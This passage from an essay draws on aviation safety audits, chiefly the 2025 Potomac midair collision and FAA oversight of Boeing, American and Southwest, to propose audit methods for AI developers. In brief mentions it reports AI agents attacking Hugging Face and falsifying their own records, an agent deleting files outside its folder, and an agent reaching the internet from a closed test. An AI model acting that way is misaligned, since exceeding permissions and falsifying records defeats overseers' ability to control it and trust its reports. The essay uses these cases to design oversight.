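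A reviewer can ask to see every problem that has been open for more than 90 days or that someone closed by accepting the risk. Two people from outside the safety team then rate 20 of these problems on the company's own scale, without seeing the original ratings. The reviewer counts how many would have gone to a more senior manager under the new ratings. Any problem that breaks a law or a commitment in the safety framework needs a separate check, because a low rating does not excuse it. The file should name the person who had the authority to grant an exception.

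### The data exist but nobody acts on them

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was following a published route along the river. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the helicopter route and the approach path were far too close. The helicopter was flying above the route's maximum height of 200 feet, but even at 200 feet, a helicopter above the east bank would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach.

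NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists what different organisations already knew about close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport.

| Record | Period | Close encounters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines, and a national programme that pools safety data |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and the pooling programme |
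| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and the pooling programme |
| Reports to NASA | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | The public |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None | The Army |
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and the pooling programme |
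| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85, all included in the row above | The FAA's air traffic organisation and the pooling programme |

The larger radar count averages about 13 encounters a day, but not all of them were dangerous. Pilots may keep apart by watching each other, and radar does not show when they are doing this. It is a coincidence that there were 85 pilot reports and also 85 closest radar events. The two counts cover different periods and use different definitions, so the match does not mean that pilots reported every close encounter.

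The rate of collision-avoidance alerts near Reagan airport was falsely reassuring. It was lower than the national rate, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7, but the equipment does not issue these alerts below 900 feet, and the jets crossed the helicopter route much lower than that. The equipment does give milder warnings at lower heights, but about half the airliners using the airport were not set up to save them for analysis.

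PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had an SMS and reviewed its pilots' reports and flight data. It could not see the radar counts and did not identify an increased risk of collision. The Army had no flight data monitoring for its helicopters. An Army official testified that defence policy required such a programme but that nobody had funded it. Radar data analysed after the accident showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights through that stretch of the route had exceeded the height limit at least once.

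The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of this information. Its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but its staff classified none of them as a near collision. They focused on whether someone had broken a rule and did not normally look for related voluntary reports.

After a near collision in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group that recommended moving or removing that part of the route. The group also wanted to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used such "hotspots" only for movements on the ground. The NTSB named the failure to review data and act on recommendations among the causes of the accident, along with the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet.

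Some of these warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The 85 pilot reports were among 16,116 ASAP reports about the airport. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation by the head of the NTSB's safety data group (Price, 2026), reports that early and later estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted even after the accident. There was no standard definition of a close encounter. But the controllers' proposals were clear even without hindsight, since they identified the danger years before the accident.

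OpenAI's staff also had alerts about their agents before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody connected them in time. A reviewer can look for this problem elsewhere by choosing one danger, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test. The company should be able to name every record that could show it, the people who can open each record, the count that would trigger action, and the person who would act. The reviewer then asks that person to provide last month's count by the end of the next day.

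If nobody can produce the count, the company is storing data without using it. The reviewer should also ask where each alarm fails, and whether on-call staff received a reasoned reply to the last five changes they proposed.

### Staff and managers describe different companies

Boeing's safety management system followed the international framework, but in February 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Some interviewees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. The panel also found that Boeing's procedures were so complex and changed so often that they confused employees.

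The best-known example of such a gap came after the panel had begun its work. On 5 January 2024, the cover over an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off. Factory workers had opened it during a repair, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had a process for recording removed parts but no record of this removal. In its final report in 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the process consistently. It also criticised the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated failures of that process.

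On the night of the collision, one controller in the Reagan airport tower was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. He told the NTSB that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes beforehand, but his supervisor said there had been no need to divide the work between two controllers during the previous hour.

Controllers at the tower said they were comfortable filing voluntary reports, and the FAA had 520 such reports about the airport from January 2011 to August 2023. Elsewhere in the air traffic organisation, however, some employees feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired. Army pilots, by contrast, felt free to raise concerns with their superiors, but those in the brigade had filed no formal hazard reports in the year before the collision. A reviewer who asked only whether people felt able to speak up would have missed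 the lack of formal reports.

Complaints about culture also need specific cases behind them. DOT OIG found that 28 of the 46 FAA oversight staff it interviewed were concerned about the culture at Southwest. Whistleblowers told the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees, that FAA officials had knowingly allowed the airline to act unsafely. The FAA investigated but could not establish that Southwest's mechanics had been under pressure to sign off unfinished work. The allegations were very general and investigators could not obtain specific incidents to check, so their result neither confirms the allegation nor clears the airline.

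At an AI developer, a reviewer can interview four managers and eight other employees separately, including a contractor and someone who works nights. The reviewer asks each of them who can stop a test at two in the morning, when someone last did so, and what happened to the last person who delayed a launch. The reviewer also asks for an example with each answer and checks it against the records.

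The managers may all say that the on-call engineer can act without approval, while the engineers say they would have to wake a director first. If the written procedure gives the engineer that authority, the engineers' misunderstanding is a finding, because in an emergency they will follow the rule as they understand it.

### The audit corrects documents

In *Audit masquerade* (2024), safety researchers Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined the corrective actions that followed safety audits. They found that these actions mostly improved documents and parts of the management system, and seldom dealt with the hazards. Such an audit can reassure managers without making the work safer. The study does not show how many accidents a different kind of audit would have prevented.

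A related problem at American Airlines was that its corrections often did not address the cause of a violation. DOT OIG took a random sample of 60 FAA compliance actions from the 2016 to 2020 fiscal years, covering 185 maintenance violations. For 171 of the violations, or 92 percent, the FAA had accepted an inadequate explanation of the cause.

| What American gave as the root cause | Cases |
|---|---|
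| Human error | 121 |
| Nothing, or a restatement of what had happened | 50 |
| A thorough investigation, but no explicit statement of the cause | 14 |
| Total | 185 |

In one case, FAA inspectors found unlabelled aircraft parts on a paper recycling bin and on top of lockers. The airline replied that the parts had been on the recycling bin and that it could not determine why. In another case, the airline gave the root cause as "complacency of the Supervisor", which does not explain why one supervisor's lapse was enough to let the mistake through.

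The 92 percent figure is harsh. The FAA guidance that rules out human error as a root cause dates from October 2020, after the violations in the sample, although the aviation industry already took that view. American also said it had discussed causes with the FAA verbally, and the FAA did not require it to write them down until mid-2018. But neither side could produce a record of those discussions, so nobody can check how good they were.

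The FAA accepted all 394 corrective actions that American Airlines proposed, and closed 20 of them before the airline could have carried them out. Eight of the 19 actions in one plan were not due for up to five and a half months. Record-keeping errors appeared in 29 of the 60 compliance actions, and DOT OIG thought weak analysis of causes might have contributed to the repeated errors.

The FAA's own inspections of American's SMS also varied greatly in depth.

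| Inspection | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | One inspector, 21 questions | One finding |
| October to December 2020 | One inspector, six general questions, no new data | No findings |
| October 2020 to March 2021 | Six inspectors, the same 21 questions | 27 findings |

The team of six found much more partly because it had more people, and partly because its members used their answers to record problems that the questions did not cover. The two later inspections overlapped, so American's SMS cannot have been both faultless and full of problems in those months.

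Documents can still be vital. In the Alaska Airlines case, a record of the removal would have told other workers that someone needed to check the bolts. A reviewer should distinguish documents that people use in their work from those that exist mainly for auditors.

A reviewer can check whether corrective actions worked by taking ten that the developer closed in the past year and trying to repeat the original failures in an isolated copy of the system. If an agent deleted files outside its folder, the reviewer gives the current agent the same task and permissions and runs the test many times, since its behavior may vary. If the only correction was a new document, the reviewer asks the people who should be using it to show where it changed something they did last month.

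### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

The audit method assumes that a company with a good safety management system (SMS) will have fewer accidents. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect, given how many governments require these systems.

Robson and colleagues (2007) systematically reviewed studies of workplace health and safety management systems. The results were generally favourable, but they considered the evidence too weak to recommend for or against any particular system. Thomas (2012) reviewed research on such systems in transport and other hazardous industries for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. Thomas found that well-run systems were associated with better safety, but findings differed on which parts of the system mattered. Much of the research also relied on what employees said about safety instead of on accidents.

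Accidents at a single airline are too rare to show whether a new system has reduced them. American and its regional partners operated nearly 6,000 flights a day in 2021, or roughly 2.2 million a year. At the 2025 average accident rate for airlines on the IOSA register, they would have about two accidents a year. If a new system cut that rate by a fifth, a researcher would need about 80 years of data before the change and another 80 after it to have even a 50 percent chance of telling the improvement from luck.

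Researchers also lack a good comparison group. Every large American airline has had to have an SMS since the 2018 deadline, so there are no similar airlines without one. Comparisons with earlier years mix the effect of the SMS with the effects of better aircraft, training and air traffic control.

Defenders of these systems can reply that accidents are the wrong measure. When auditors found that American's explanations of causes were weak, the airline had gone almost two decades without a fatal accident, so its accident record had given no sign of the problem. The NTSB found serious gaps in how the FAA's air traffic organisation and the Army managed safety, and recommended that they strengthen their systems rather than abandon them.

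It can be reasonable to blame an accident on a badly implemented safety management system (SMS), but if people explain every accident this way, no accident can ever count against the idea of SMS. Its defenders need to say in advance what a good system should achieve, such as faster detection of problems or fewer repeated failures.

AI developers could produce better evidence than airlines have, because they can run experiments that airlines could not try with passengers. In isolated tests, a developer could switch on a new control for a randomly chosen half of its agents' runs and compare the number of unauthorised actions in each half. Until someone does such studies, a reviewer can promise a board that an audit will look for specific weaknesses, but not that it will reduce serious incidents by a given amount.

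### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Aviation has strong unions, decades of accident records, equipment that changes slowly, and a regulator that can ground an airline. Some parts of the audit method do not need all of these.

| Feature of aviation | What depends on it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing regulator | Forcing a company to correct a problem it would prefer to ignore | Finding the problem |
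| Slowly changing equipment | Long intervals between audits; trust in old corrections | Checking whether staff follow a procedure |
| Unions | Agreements on the use of data; protection for people who report | Reading logs and case files |
| Long accident records | Estimates of how likely and severe an event is | Investigating one incident thoroughly |

The FAA knew about Southwest's weight errors for nearly two years and did not make the airline stop. In an action plan, the FAA (2022) still described itself as not fully prepared to oversee airlines' safety management systems. The power to withdraw a licence therefore does not guarantee good oversight. But without that power, an audit of an AI developer depends even more on whether the developer's board or customers will insist on corrections.

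The pilots' union at American Airlines complained to the DOT OIG in February 2017 about the airline's test flights, including its use of unqualified pilots. An earlier letter to the FAA had gone largely unanswered for more than 18 months. Two days after the audit of Southwest came out, the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association's *The DOT OIG Report on Safety* (2020) publicly called for a new mindset. Staff at AI developers generally have no union, so an engineer with a similar complaint may have to make it alone. A written promise against retaliation helps, but it doesn't give the engineer an organisation that will keep pressing the issue.

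AI developers release new models often and have few past incidents to learn from, so their estimates of a risk may be little more than guesses. Aviation has some of the same trouble. The people responsible for Reagan airport had large amounts of data but no agreed definition of when aircraft were "too close".

A more basic objection is that AI agents, unlike aircraft, can falsify their own records, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The aviation method has no procedure for this, so a reviewer must also use methods from computer security.

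People who want AI developers to learn from aviation often propose something more modest than copying the whole system. McGregor (2020) cited aviation as a model when he presented the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI systems that is meant to help developers avoid repeating one another's failures. Neither his database nor the systematic incident logs METR called for would require slowly changing equipment or a licensing regulator. But the Washington collision shows that collecting reports is not enough, because the people who had most of the data did not act on it.
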